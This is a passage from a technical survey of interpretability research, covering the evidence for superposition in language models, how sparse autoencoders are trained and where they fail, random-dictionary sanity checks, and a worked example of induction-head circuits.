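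In the fourth-power network, each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. When the researchers moved one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons, the network's largest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. This is much better evidence for the proposed code than a low loss, because it tests the code directly. However, the outputs were too small, with an average slope of about 0.81 instead of the exact ReLU's 1. Language models train on neither of these losses, so the experiment shows that training can find shared computation under a suitable objective, but not whether next-token prediction is one.

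## Checking whether a trained transformer stores features in superposition

In a language model, neither the features nor their directions are known. To show superposition, a researcher has to choose a site in the model, name the features, and find a single decoder that recovers more of them on held-out text than the site has dimensions. Shi and colleagues call the number of features recovered per dimension the packing degree, which cannot exceed 1 if the feature directions are orthogonal. In GELU-4L, whose residual stream has 512 dimensions, recovering 513 features would be enough to show superposition.

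Two things could inflate such a count. The features might all depend on a few underlying variables, the way a thousand city names can stand for different values of two coordinates. The decoder might also pick up properties that the model never learned to represent, because many combinations of a layer's inputs can be decoded even when its weights are random. So the listed features need to vary separately, and the experiment needs an untrained network with the same architecture for comparison. None of the studies below makes this count. Their evidence is indirect and comes mostly from neurons and the unembedding matrix.

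### Why polysemantic neurons do not settle it

If an MLP layer responds to more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. But neurons can also be polysemantic when the feature directions are orthogonal and rotated away from the neuron axes, as in the earlier 45° example, so polysemantic neurons alone don't show that a layer has more features than neurons.

Lecomte and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues review, found another cause, known as incidental polysemanticity. They studied models large enough to give every feature its own orthogonal direction. Random initial weights can push several features towards the same neuron, and noise or regularisation that favours sparse activations can keep them there, even if other neurons are unused.

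Features could share a neuron by chance, even without a shortage of dimensions. If each of 512 features is assigned at random to one of 512 neurons, about 26% of the neurons end up with two or more features and about 37% with none. With 5,120 neurons, about 24 still have more than one feature.

It is also hard to judge whether a neuron is polysemantic. Researchers often label a neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it most. According to Shi and colleagues, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found coherent patterns in such inputs about as often for random directions as for trained neurons. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points to another confound, that inputs expressing different concepts may share a word. A neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about loans looks polysemantic, but it may just be responding to the word.

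### Neurons that share word pairs

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for superposition in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes, which are linear classifiers limited to a small number of neurons in one MLP layer, and lowered that limit from 256 neurons to 1. If a probe detects a feature well with a single neuron, the layer may have a dedicated neuron for it. If the probe needs several neurons, the layer may spread the feature across them. They tested over 100 yes-or-no features in ten categories, including the language of a text, parts of speech and facts about people.

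The important tests for superposition used 21 compound terms such as "social security", whose two words mean something different together than apart. The negative examples included pairs that contained only one of the two words, so a probe could not succeed by detecting "security" alone. For each term, the researchers found many single neurons that distinguished it from the negative examples almost perfectly.

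On a wider sample of text, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated word sequences. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations came from German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at the top examples would have missed both English phrases.

Groups of neurons did better. Three neurons in one layer each fired on "social security" and mostly did not fire when only one of the two words was present. Each also fired on other inputs, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination in the sample. To see why a sum helps, suppose each neuron fired on a random 1% of word pairs. Only one pair in a million would then activate all three.

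Word pairs are well suited to superposition. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, far more than a layer has neurons. Only one pair can end at any given position, so interference from several pairs never accumulates.

The weights provided some further evidence of superposition. In an idealised model of word-sequence detection in superposition, neurons have large input weights and large negative biases, which stop weak interference from activating them. Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mainly in early layers, and inferred that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses much more superposition than the rest. In the middle layers they found neurons that seemed to respond to a single context, such as French text or Go code, so the use of superposition may vary between layers of the same model. Setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in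 the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the largest model.

Composition could also explain the three-neuron result. A model might have one neuron for living people, one for women and one for footballers. A probe using all three neurons would then detect living female footballers accurately, and a probe using one would not, even though no features overlap. The researchers could rule out a related case, in which a broad feature is a collection of narrower ones, because the neurons for the narrower features would not fire together. As Shi and colleagues note, this check does not rule out a combination like the footballer example. The researchers also did not try to show that a layer holds more features than neurons, which would take far more than 21 terms.

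Each sparse probe also read only one layer, so it could not detect a feature that the model builds up over several layers. Gurnee and colleagues thought it almost certain that models spread features this way, but left studying it for later work.

### What the scaling of loss implies

The loss of language models falls as a power law with model size. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that superposition is an important reason for this. They trained the toy model on data in which the i-th most common feature was active with frequency proportional to $1/i^\alpha$, and used weight decay to control how many features the model stored.

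With strong weight decay, the model stored roughly the m most common features and dropped the others. Its loss was then proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features. For α above 1, that total falls as $1/m^{\alpha-1}$, so the rate of improvement depended on the data.

The researchers then reversed the weight decay so that it pushed every direction towards length 1. The model now stored all the features, and its loss came from interference between them. By the earlier bound, many evenly spread directions have an average squared overlap of about 1/m, so the loss, which is a squared error, should fall as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. In the experiments, it did so for α up to about 1.5. At higher α, the rare features, which overlap more, dominated the loss, and it fell as a power of m with an exponent of about 2(α − 1).

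To apply this to language models, Liu and colleagues treated every token as a feature and its vector in the unembedding matrix as the feature's direction. They examined four families of models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between token vectors fell roughly as 1/m. Token frequencies had an α near 1, for which the toy model predicts a loss exponent of 1. The researchers fitted

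$$L = \frac{C}{m^{a}} + L_0$$

where $L_0$ is the part of the loss that does not depend on model size, and obtained a = 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results on the Chinchilla models they inferred a similar exponent, 0.88 ± 0.06.

These exponents are close to the prediction, but they do not establish the mechanism. If tokens are the features, then features always outnumber dimensions, because a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and the models have at most a few thousand dimensions. The token vectors must therefore overlap, whatever the earlier layers do. The 1/m overlap is also weak evidence, since directions drawn at random in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of exactly 1/m. An untrained unembedding matrix would show the same overlap. The study also did not measure the intermediate layers, where superposition is in dispute.

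The wider models were also deeper, so the fitted exponent isolates the effect of width only if the loss from limited depth falls at a similar rate to the loss from limited width, as Liu and colleagues suppose. Other theories also predict that loss falls as 1/m, for example because independent errors average out, although Liu and colleagues think that explanation applies mainly to models with more parameters than they need. A better test, as Shi and colleagues suggest, would be to check whether measured interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or the feature frequencies.

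Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, followed up the question of depth by training small transformers in 152 configurations of depth and width, with 0.3 to 50 million parameters. For each one they computed a measure that is large when the outputs respond strongly, and in similar ways, to changes in different inputs. Among models of equal size, this measure correlated with the loss at 0.95 or higher from 10 million parameters upwards, but slightly negatively at 1 and 1.6 million. The measure does not count features, and a low value does not prove that a network has learned to share dimensions among them. In a toy experiment by Sun and colleagues, the measure and the loss both fell as the training set grew very large, yet with the most data the network still did slightly worse than a constant guess (a loss of 0.9932 against 0.9924).

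### Features that are not single directions

Counting features requires deciding what counts as a feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) divides the linear representation hypothesis into two claims: that every representation lies along a line, and that an activation is a sparse sum of such representations. It challenges the first. According to Shi and colleagues, the paper found circles for weekdays, months and years, and patching these two-dimensional subspaces changed the models' answers on two tasks. This is causal evidence that the models used the subspaces in those tasks, but it doesn't establish what the underlying features are. Correlated one-dimensional features can also produce a circle, as they did for the months in the toy model trained on Wikipedia.

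The same activations can count as superposition or not, depending on what we call a feature. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle in a plane, and each input names exactly one day, with every day equally common. If each day is a feature, the plane holds seven features in two dimensions, or 3.5 per dimension. A decoder that picks the day with the highest reading is always right, but the best linear decoder reaches an $R^2$ of only 1/3, so this is nonlinear superposition. If the day of the week is instead one two-dimensional feature, it exactly fills the plane and there is no superposition.

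For features that occupy whole subspaces, a researcher can compare the sum of the subspaces' dimensions with m. If the sum is larger, the subspaces cannot all be at right angles to each other. Curved features are harder to count. Shi and colleagues describe a counting task in which the model's representation follows a curve. One number can locate a point on a curve, but the curve may bend through many dimensions. A method that looks for single directions will split the curve into pieces, and the number of pieces is a poor guide to the number of features.

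### Working explanation or open hypothesis

Many researchers use superposition as their working explanation. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) start from the linear representation hypothesis and superposition, and describe sparse dictionaries as the natural tool if "one believes these hypotheses." They trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and found that many of the latents were interpretable. But designers choose the size of a dictionary, so it does not measure how many features the model has. Liu and colleagues go further and consider strong superposition in language models confirmed.

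Barez and colleagues disagree, calling superposition in large language models "a hypothesis, not an established fact". They accept that many latents are easier to interpret than neurons and that changing some latents changes a model's behaviour. But they object that sparse dictionaries can find interpretable latents even without superposition, and that polysemantic neurons have other possible causes. Shi and colleagues add that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model.

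Much of the case for superposition shows only that it is plausible. Text seems to have far more properties worth tracking than a layer has dimensions, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that a layer could hold them in linearly readable form if few were active at once. It does not prove that training produces such weights. Barez and colleagues' judgement therefore fits the evidence better, at least for the layers between the embedding and the unembedding. Among those layers, the evidence for superposition is strongest in the early MLP layers, where groups of polysemantic neurons detect word pairs. It is weaker in the middle layers, where some neurons seem to have a single function and where Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries.

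## Recovering superposed features with sparse autoencoders

A probe can test only for a feature that a researcher has already thought of, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be used to search for features without specifying them in advance. An SAE is a small network trained to reconstruct a model's activation vectors, each as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large set called a dictionary. Each direction belongs to a learned unit called a latent, whose value is the direction's weight in the sum. If a layer's activations are sums of sparse features, the dictionary's directions may match the feature directions $w_i$, and the latents' values may match the strengths $f_i$. Until tests confirm this match, a latent is only a candidate for a feature.

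When the concept is known in advance, a supervised method usually does better than an SAE. Shi and colleagues review a comparison on 500 concepts in which linear probes and other supervised methods detected concepts more accurately than SAE latents did. In another comparison, logistic regression on the activations outperformed probes built on latents on average, even when labels were scarce or noisy. The main reason to train an SAE is therefore to find concepts that nobody has specified in advance.

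### From activations to named latents

The first step in training a sparse autoencoder is to choose which of the model's activations to train it on. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet because it has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute, and because they expected to find abstract features there.

The researcher then runs the model on a large body of text and saves the activation vector at every token. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 500 million tokens of web text for each dictionary. The text limits what an SAE can find, because a feature active on one token in ten million appears only about 50 times in a sample of that size.

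Two settings shape the dictionary: its width N (the number of latents) and L0 (the average number of latents active on a token). For Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents with an L0 between 80 and 320. Neither setting has a known correct value. According to Shi and colleagues, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that latents mix correlated features when L0 is too low and form other, degenerate mixtures when it is too high.

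In the original design, the encoder computes the latents z from the activation h, and the decoder rebuilds h from the latents:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\, h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}\, z + b_{dec}$$

Column i of $W_{dec}$ is the direction $d_i$ of latent i. Training minimises the average of

$$L = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i\, \|d_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which discourages the use of many latents, and λ sets its weight. It includes the length of each column because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns. Many versions fix the length of every column at 1 instead.

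Suppose an SAE has learned exactly the directions of the triangle of three features in a plane, which are at 120° to one another. Its encoder rows and decoder columns are both (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Let λ be 0.2, each encoder bias −0.1 and the decoder bias zero. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, then h = (1, 0). The encoder computes 0.9, −0.6 and −0.6, the ReLU changes these to 0.9, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns (0.9, 0). The squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.18, so the loss is 0.19. With encoder biases of zero, the reconstruction would be perfect, but the penalty would be 0.2, so the loss would be higher, at 0.2.

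During training, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes, researchers track the share of latents that are active and the reconstruction error on held-out activations. They usually report the error as explained variance:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|h - \mathbb{E}[h]\|^2}$$

Each of the dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained took about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor.

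To name a latent, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. Random directions can also have coherent top passages, so researchers need to test the description on other text. Korznikov and colleagues followed a procedure in which GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from up to 15 top passages. A separate copy of GPT-4o-mini then used the description to predict which of 100 other passages would activate the latent. Half of them did, at varying strengths. The automated interpretability score is the share of correct predictions, and guessing gives 0.5. A high score shows that the description predicts when the latent is active, but testing whether the model under study uses the latent requires an intervention.

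### Shrinkage, dead latents and other side effects

The loss of 0.19 in the example is an instance of shrinkage. If one latent represents a feature of strength t, the loss $(t - z)^2 + \lambda z$ is lowest at $z = t - \lambda/2$. So the L1 penalty reduces every active latent by λ/2 and sets to zero any that would otherwise be below λ/2.

The Gated SAE fixes this by computing separately whether a latent is active and how strong it is, and applying the penalty only to the first computation. Shi and colleagues report that at many sites it needed about half as many active latents as the original design for the same reconstruction quality. Most of the gain came from better directions, and only a small part from undoing shrinkage. Human raters who did not know which design a latent came from found latents from both about equally interpretable.

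JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold. A value above the threshold passes through unchanged, and any other value becomes zero. In the triangle example, a threshold of 0.1 with zero encoder bias would give exactly 1, 0 and 0. Training penalises the number of active latents instead of their total strength, so the penalty does not shrink their values. The count has no useful gradient, so training uses an approximate one.

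TopK removes the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents on each token, so researchers can set L0 directly. Gao and colleagues, whose results Shi and colleagues review, also used TopK to tackle dead latents, which are never active and tend to stay that way because they get no training signal. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents in their large dictionaries died. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error the others leave. With both remedies, only 7% of latents were dead in a dictionary of 16 million for GPT-4. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so a token with more content can use more latents.

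All these variants minimise squared error, which gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most. These need not be the directions that affect the model's output. Braun and colleagues, whose study Shi and colleagues also cover, found that an ordinary SAE had assigned 593 latents to one high-variance direction. Ablating that direction after the first token barely changed the output. An SAE they trained to preserve the model's output probabilities and later activations used two latents for the same direction.

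### What large dictionaries found

By 2024, several groups had applied SAEs to large models. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and also to pictures of it, though the SAE was trained only on text. Others responded to neuroscience, errors in code, sarcasm or deception. Changing the values of selected latents changed the model's output in ways that matched their descriptions. The researchers chose these examples and tuned the strength of each change by hand, so the results show that such latents exist but not how common they are.

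Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. In the largest dictionary 65% were dead, which leaves about 12 million live latents. The middle dictionary had about 2.7 million live latents, and the smallest about 1.03 million. Because the number of live latents grows with the dictionary size that the researchers chose, it is not a count of the model's features. It also depends on the definition of "dead", because a latent that detects something found once in 100 million tokens would probably look dead in this sample. Several latents can also share one feature, while other features have no latent. Templeton and colleagues thought that their dictionaries were far from complete.

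Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs, covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Training the SAEs took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Gemma Scope warns that 30 million latents would not prove that there are 30 million features.

### Splitting, absorption and merging

Widening a dictionary often replaces one latent with several narrower ones, which researchers call splitting. A latent for punctuation might become separate latents for commas and full stops. Splitting could reveal real distinctions in the model, but the loss can favour it even when there are none.

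In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) reproduced the effect on artificial data. Shi and colleagues describe a test with two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so only two features existed. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents for every λ up to about 7.

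Makelov and colleagues also studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". The correct name comes either first or second in the opening clause, and an SAE spread this binary property over at least ten latents. These latents were active on small, mostly separate sets of prompts, and the sets had no evident meaning.

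In absorption, a latent for a general concept goes silent on some inputs that contain the concept, because a latent for something more specific has taken over its work. Chanin and colleagues derived this from the loss, as Shi and colleagues recount. Suppose that feature 1 is "starts with S" and feature 2 is "the word short", so feature 2 is active only when feature 1 is. Their directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ are at right angles and have length 1, and both features have strength 1 when active. Consider a dictionary without biases, whose encoder rows $u_i$ and decoder columns $d_i$ depend on a number δ between 0 and 1:

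$$u_1 = w_1 - \delta w_2, \quad u_2 = w_2, \quad d_1 = w_1, \quad d_2 = w_2 + \delta w_1$$

On a word such as "sun", $h = w_1$ and only latent 1 is active, with value 1. On "short", $h = w_1 + w_2$, and the latents are 1 − δ and 1. The decoder returns

$$(1 - \delta)\,w_1 + (w_2 + \delta w_1) = w_1 + w_2$$

The reconstruction is therefore perfect for every δ, but the sum of the latents on "short" is 2 − δ. A penalty on that sum is lowest at δ = 1, where latent 1 is zero on "short". Including column lengths in the penalty weakens the effect but does not remove it, since the penalty on "short" still falls from 2λ at δ = 0 to $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$ at δ = 1. The two features here are at right angles, so absorption can occur without superposition.

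In Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that detected words beginning with S well but did not activate on "short", where a latent for that word was active. Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits, while zeroing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared when they removed the component aligned with a probe for S from the "short" latent's direction.

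Matryoshka SAEs train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation by themselves. The smallest part must reconstruct it without the specific latents that come later, so its general latents have to stay active on all the inputs they cover. On first-letter features in Gemma-2-2B, this cut the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05 at the same sparsity, while explained variance fell by two percentage points. But this evidence comes from spelling, and in board-game models with known features, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs.

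Features that occur together can cause the opposite error, in which one latent merges several features. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that reconstruction alone cannot separate two features that always appear together. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are at right angles and always have the same strength $f$, two latents incur a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda f$, while a single latent along $w_1 + w_2$ incurs only $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda f$ and reconstructs equally well. Merging also occurs when features are only correlated and the dictionary has too few latents. A merged latent may still describe the model correctly, because the toy networks of the earlier experiments also merged correlated features when they had too few dimensions to represent them separately.

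Researchers can detect splitting by comparing dictionaries of different widths. To detect absorption, they need inputs that contain the concept but don't activate the latent, because the passages that activate it most strongly can all fit its description. To detect merging, they need inputs that contain one of the two features but not the other.

### Different runs give different latents

If the latents were the model's own units, training the SAE a second time should recover them. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines an SAE as identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data are guaranteed to give approximately the same directions and latent values, apart from their order and sign. The paper notes that SAEs are unstable from run to run in practice.

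How much SAE latents vary between training runs depends on the setting. Shi and colleagues report that Leask and colleagues trained two small dictionaries of 3,072 latents on GPT-2 from different random starting weights. For 94% of the latents in one, the other contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By contrast, SAEs trained only to preserve the model's output found different latents in different runs.

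Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), also covered by Shi and colleagues, found in their experiments that the stable latents held most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable latents mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but their directions lay in subspaces that recurred across runs. By analogy, two runs might find the same plane but draw different pairs of axes in it. A description of the plane would then hold for both runs, while a description of one run's axis would be of little use in the other.

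Comparisons between runs can also overstate stability. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) examined one design reputed to be stable and found that its runs had shared starting weights. The advantage disappeared when the starting weights were independent.

### What the dictionary leaves out

The residual, $h - \hat h$, is the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. In Claude 3 Sonnet it held up to 35% of the variance. Engels and colleagues measured how it changes with width on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and Shi and colleagues give their fit for the unexplained share as

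$$0.186 + 2.708\, N^{-0.317}$$

This formula gives 0.31 for 16,384 latents and 0.22 for a million. When extrapolated to larger dictionaries, it never falls below 0.186. That limit comes from a fitted curve, and a different kind of dictionary might do better. The limit also doesn't follow from the minimum overlap of crowded feature directions, because that bound applies to reading feature values linearly, while 0.186 is an error in reconstructing h with a nonlinear encoder.

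The residual, the part of an activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, is partly predictable. Engels and colleagues could predict its squared length from the activation with an $R^2$ of 0.70 to 0.95, and the residual vector itself with an $R^2$ of 0.15 to 0.72. Large and small dictionaries tended to fail on the same tokens. Possible reasons for these failures include features too rare for the dictionary to learn, curved features that span several dimensions, and parts of the activation that are not sparse.

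Researchers also need to account for the residual, the part of an activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, when explaining behaviour. Marks and colleagues used circuits of about 100 latents, plus the residual, to explain how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. When they removed the residuals from the residual stream, the model's performance collapsed, which showed that the latents explained only part of the computation and that much of the rest depended on the residual. Methods that trace circuits through transcoders, which predict an MLP's output instead of reconstructing its input, have the same problem.

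### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an SAE must learn its directions to score high on the usual metrics. They trained three kinds of control on real activations. In the frozen-decoder control, the decoder columns stay at random values while the rest of the SAE trains. In the frozen-encoder control, the encoder's weights stay at random values instead, so random projections largely determine when each latent is active. In the soft-frozen control, each decoder column can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

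On automated interpretability, the paper's headline figures are 0.87 for the controls and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE scored 0.88. These scores come from single runs. For the other metrics, the researchers averaged three runs. The following scores are for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probe on one latent | Probe on five latents | Causal editing |
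|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probes predict concepts such as a person's profession or the sentiment of a review. Causal editing swaps latents between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo". The score is high if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

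Korznikov and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the controls match trained SAEs. Their headline figures compare the trained SAE with whichever control did best on each metric, but no single control did well on every metric. Across models and layers, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the controls in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. At the other two sites tested, every dictionary scored close to 0.5 on causal editing, so that metric could hardly separate good dictionaries from bad ones there.

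The soft-frozen control is also less random than it sounds. Its cosine limit of 0.8 lets a column turn by up to 37°, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction initially at right angles to it. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. With a stricter limit of 0.95, which permits only 18°, explained variance fell to 0.69, but causal editing was still 0.68 and one-latent probing 0.64.

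An interpretability score of 0.90 is poor evidence that SAE training found the right directions, because a dictionary with tightly restricted directions scores almost as high. This matters because researchers often cite interpretable latents as the main sign of success. These results do not, however, show that SAEs learn nothing.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, made about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 latents and the correct L0. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 0.67 of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine above 0.8 with any learned direction. TopK recovered 99.9% of them on the same data. When some features were much rarer than others, all four designs tested explained about 0.71 of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the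 directions, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common features.

This test is hard because, with k = 20 and n = 3,200, $k \ln(n/k)$ from the theory of sparse recovery is about 100, the full width of the layer. TopK still succeeded, so the directions were learnable and the other designs' failure was not inevitable. Its success also shows that explaining 0.67 of the variance is weak evidence of having found the directions. TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where its partly frozen versions again scored close to the trained one.

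### Evidence from chess and a known circuit

Two earlier studies found clearer differences between trained and random networks or dictionaries. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used small transformers trained on lists of moves from chess and Othello games. The lists never show the board, but tracking it helps a model predict legal moves. The state of the board therefore provides a partial list of true features, such as "there is a knight on f3". For chess, 12 kinds of piece on 64 squares give 768 such properties.

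Their coverage score takes the best single latent for each property g in the list G:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_{i,\,t}\; F_1\big(z_i > t\, z_i^{max};\; g\big)$$

Here $z_i^{max}$ is the highest value that latent i reaches, t is a threshold between 0 and 1, and $F_1$ combines precision and recall. A second score, board reconstruction, uses the latents that indicated a given piece on a given square with at least 95% precision in training games. If any of these latents is active, the piece is predicted to be on that square.

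| What the researchers read | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Best SAEs on the trained chess model | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAEs on an untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Judging by the scores Shi and colleagues report, the SAEs clearly picked up something the transformer had learned, but they recovered much less than linear probes did. Reliable but narrow latents would explain why board reconstruction is so much higher than coverage, since several of them together can represent one property.

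Superficial cues can raise even the board reconstruction score. In layer 1, where probes found little information about the board, the score still reached 0.52 because many pieces were on their starting squares. It fell to 0.01 when Karvonen and colleagues excluded those squares.

The chess comparison replaces the trained transformer with a random one and trains the SAE without restrictions, whereas Korznikov and colleagues keep the trained transformer and restrict the SAE. The comparison therefore does not directly address their findings. An SAE with a partly frozen dictionary might also do well on chess.

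Makelov and colleagues' work on "Mary" and "John" is a closer match. Earlier research had identified the attention heads that solve this task in GPT-2 small, so they knew which properties of a sentence to look for. Their sparse-control test takes two prompts that differ in one property, such as a name. It changes only a few latents and measures how closely the output then matches the other prompt's, compared with patching in the whole activation. Shi and colleagues report that dictionaries with a frozen random decoder did markedly worse on this test than trained ones.

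The limit on the number of changes may explain why this test distinguishes between the dictionaries when the Paris edit often does not. Makelov and colleagues point out that an edit proves little if it changes many latents, because enough random directions can add up to almost any vector. An edit that changes only a few latents can succeed only if some of their directions already lie close to what the model uses. But the test covers one task in one small model, and their SAEs gave less control than a dictionary built from labelled examples. SAEs trained on general text also needed more edits than SAEs trained on the task's own sentences.

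### Tests to ask for

What a reader should ask for depends on the claim:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The dictionary reflects what the model learned | The same SAE trained on an untrained copy of the model |
| Training found meaningful directions | Partly frozen dictionaries, scored on the same metrics |
| A latent detects a concept | Its misses as well as its top passages, compared with a linear probe |
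| A latent is one of the model's own units | A run from independent starting weights, and a dictionary of another width |
| The model uses a latent | An edit of a few latents, compared with patching the whole activation |
| The latents explain a behaviour | The behaviour after removing the residual |

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their controls with the same data and settings as the SAE under study, repeating the comparison with several seeds, and measuring the gap between the SAE and the controls separately on each metric. A large gap would be better evidence than a high SAE score.

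Small differences between SAEs' benchmark scores are often noise. Chanin (2026), whose audit Shi and colleagues summarise, repeatedly ran SAEBench, a widely used set of tests, on the same dictionary. Scores varied by 0.2% for some probing tests and by 23% for one test of whether latents keep concepts separate. Two scores from single runs had to differ by almost four times the metric's standard deviation before the difference was reliable at the 95% level.

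A dictionary with known features can reveal that a metric rewards the wrong thing, which repetition cannot do. Chanin built such a dictionary from artificial data, using the true directions and their exact strengths, and compared its scores with those of 35 trained dictionaries. On SAEBench's test of removing spurious correlations, 11 of the trained dictionaries ranked above it.

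## Building in-context copying from two attention heads

Once a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", "Dursley" is a good guess after each later "Mrs". A model that did not see the name in training can predict it only from the earlier text. An induction circuit makes such predictions with two attention heads, a previous-token head and an induction head in a later layer. When the text contains A B … A, the circuit raises the probability that B comes next, whatever tokens A and B are. Elhage and colleagues found the circuit in small transformers without MLPs, where it follows directly from the formulas for the QK and OV circuits.

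### The circuit on five tokens

After the sequence A B C D A, the model should predict B. We write $e_A$ for the embedding of A and assume that the four tokens' embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

The previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. Its OV circuit, written P here, copies the embedding it finds there into a separate part of the residual stream. At B's position, the stream then holds

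$$x_2 = e_B + P e_A$$

The second term is a mark showing that A came just before.

The induction head computes its query from the embedding of the last A and its keys from the marks. Suppose its weights give a score of 5 when the query token and the mark agree, and 0 otherwise. Only position 2 carries the mark A, so its attention weight is $e^5/(e^5+4)$, or 148.4/152.4:

| Position | Token | Mark | Match score | Attention from the last A |
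|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.974 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | D | C | 0 | 0.007 |
| 5 | A | D | 0 | 0.007 |

The induction head's OV circuit then copies the attended tokens by raising each token's logit in proportion to the attention it receives. Suppose full attention to a token raises its logit by 4. The logits then rise by 3.90 for B, 0.05 for A, and 0.03 each for C and D. If nothing else affects the logits and the vocabulary has only these four tokens, the probability of B rises from 0.25 to 0.94.

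The key at position 2 depends on A and the value depends on B, so the head finds the right position without using the token it copies.

The table leaves position 1 unmarked, but a real attention head has to attend to something. At position 1 it could only attend to that position, which would mark it A and create a false match. The models of Elhage and colleagues avoid this with a special token at the start of every text. This token takes some of the attention, which lowers 0.974 to 0.967. It also gives the induction head somewhere to attend when the current token has not occurred before. The value vector at the start token is small, so the head then changes the prediction very little.

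### Longer texts need higher match scores

If one of T positions matches with score β and the others score 0, the matching position receives

$$\frac{e^\beta}{e^\beta + T - 1}$$

At a fixed score, attention to the match falls as the text gets longer. To keep it at 0.97, β has to be $\ln(0.97/0.03) + \ln(T-1)$:

| Positions | Attention at a score of 5 | Score needed for 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.974 | 4.9 |
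| 100 | 0.60 | 8.1 |
| 2,048 | 0.07 | 11.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 17.3 |

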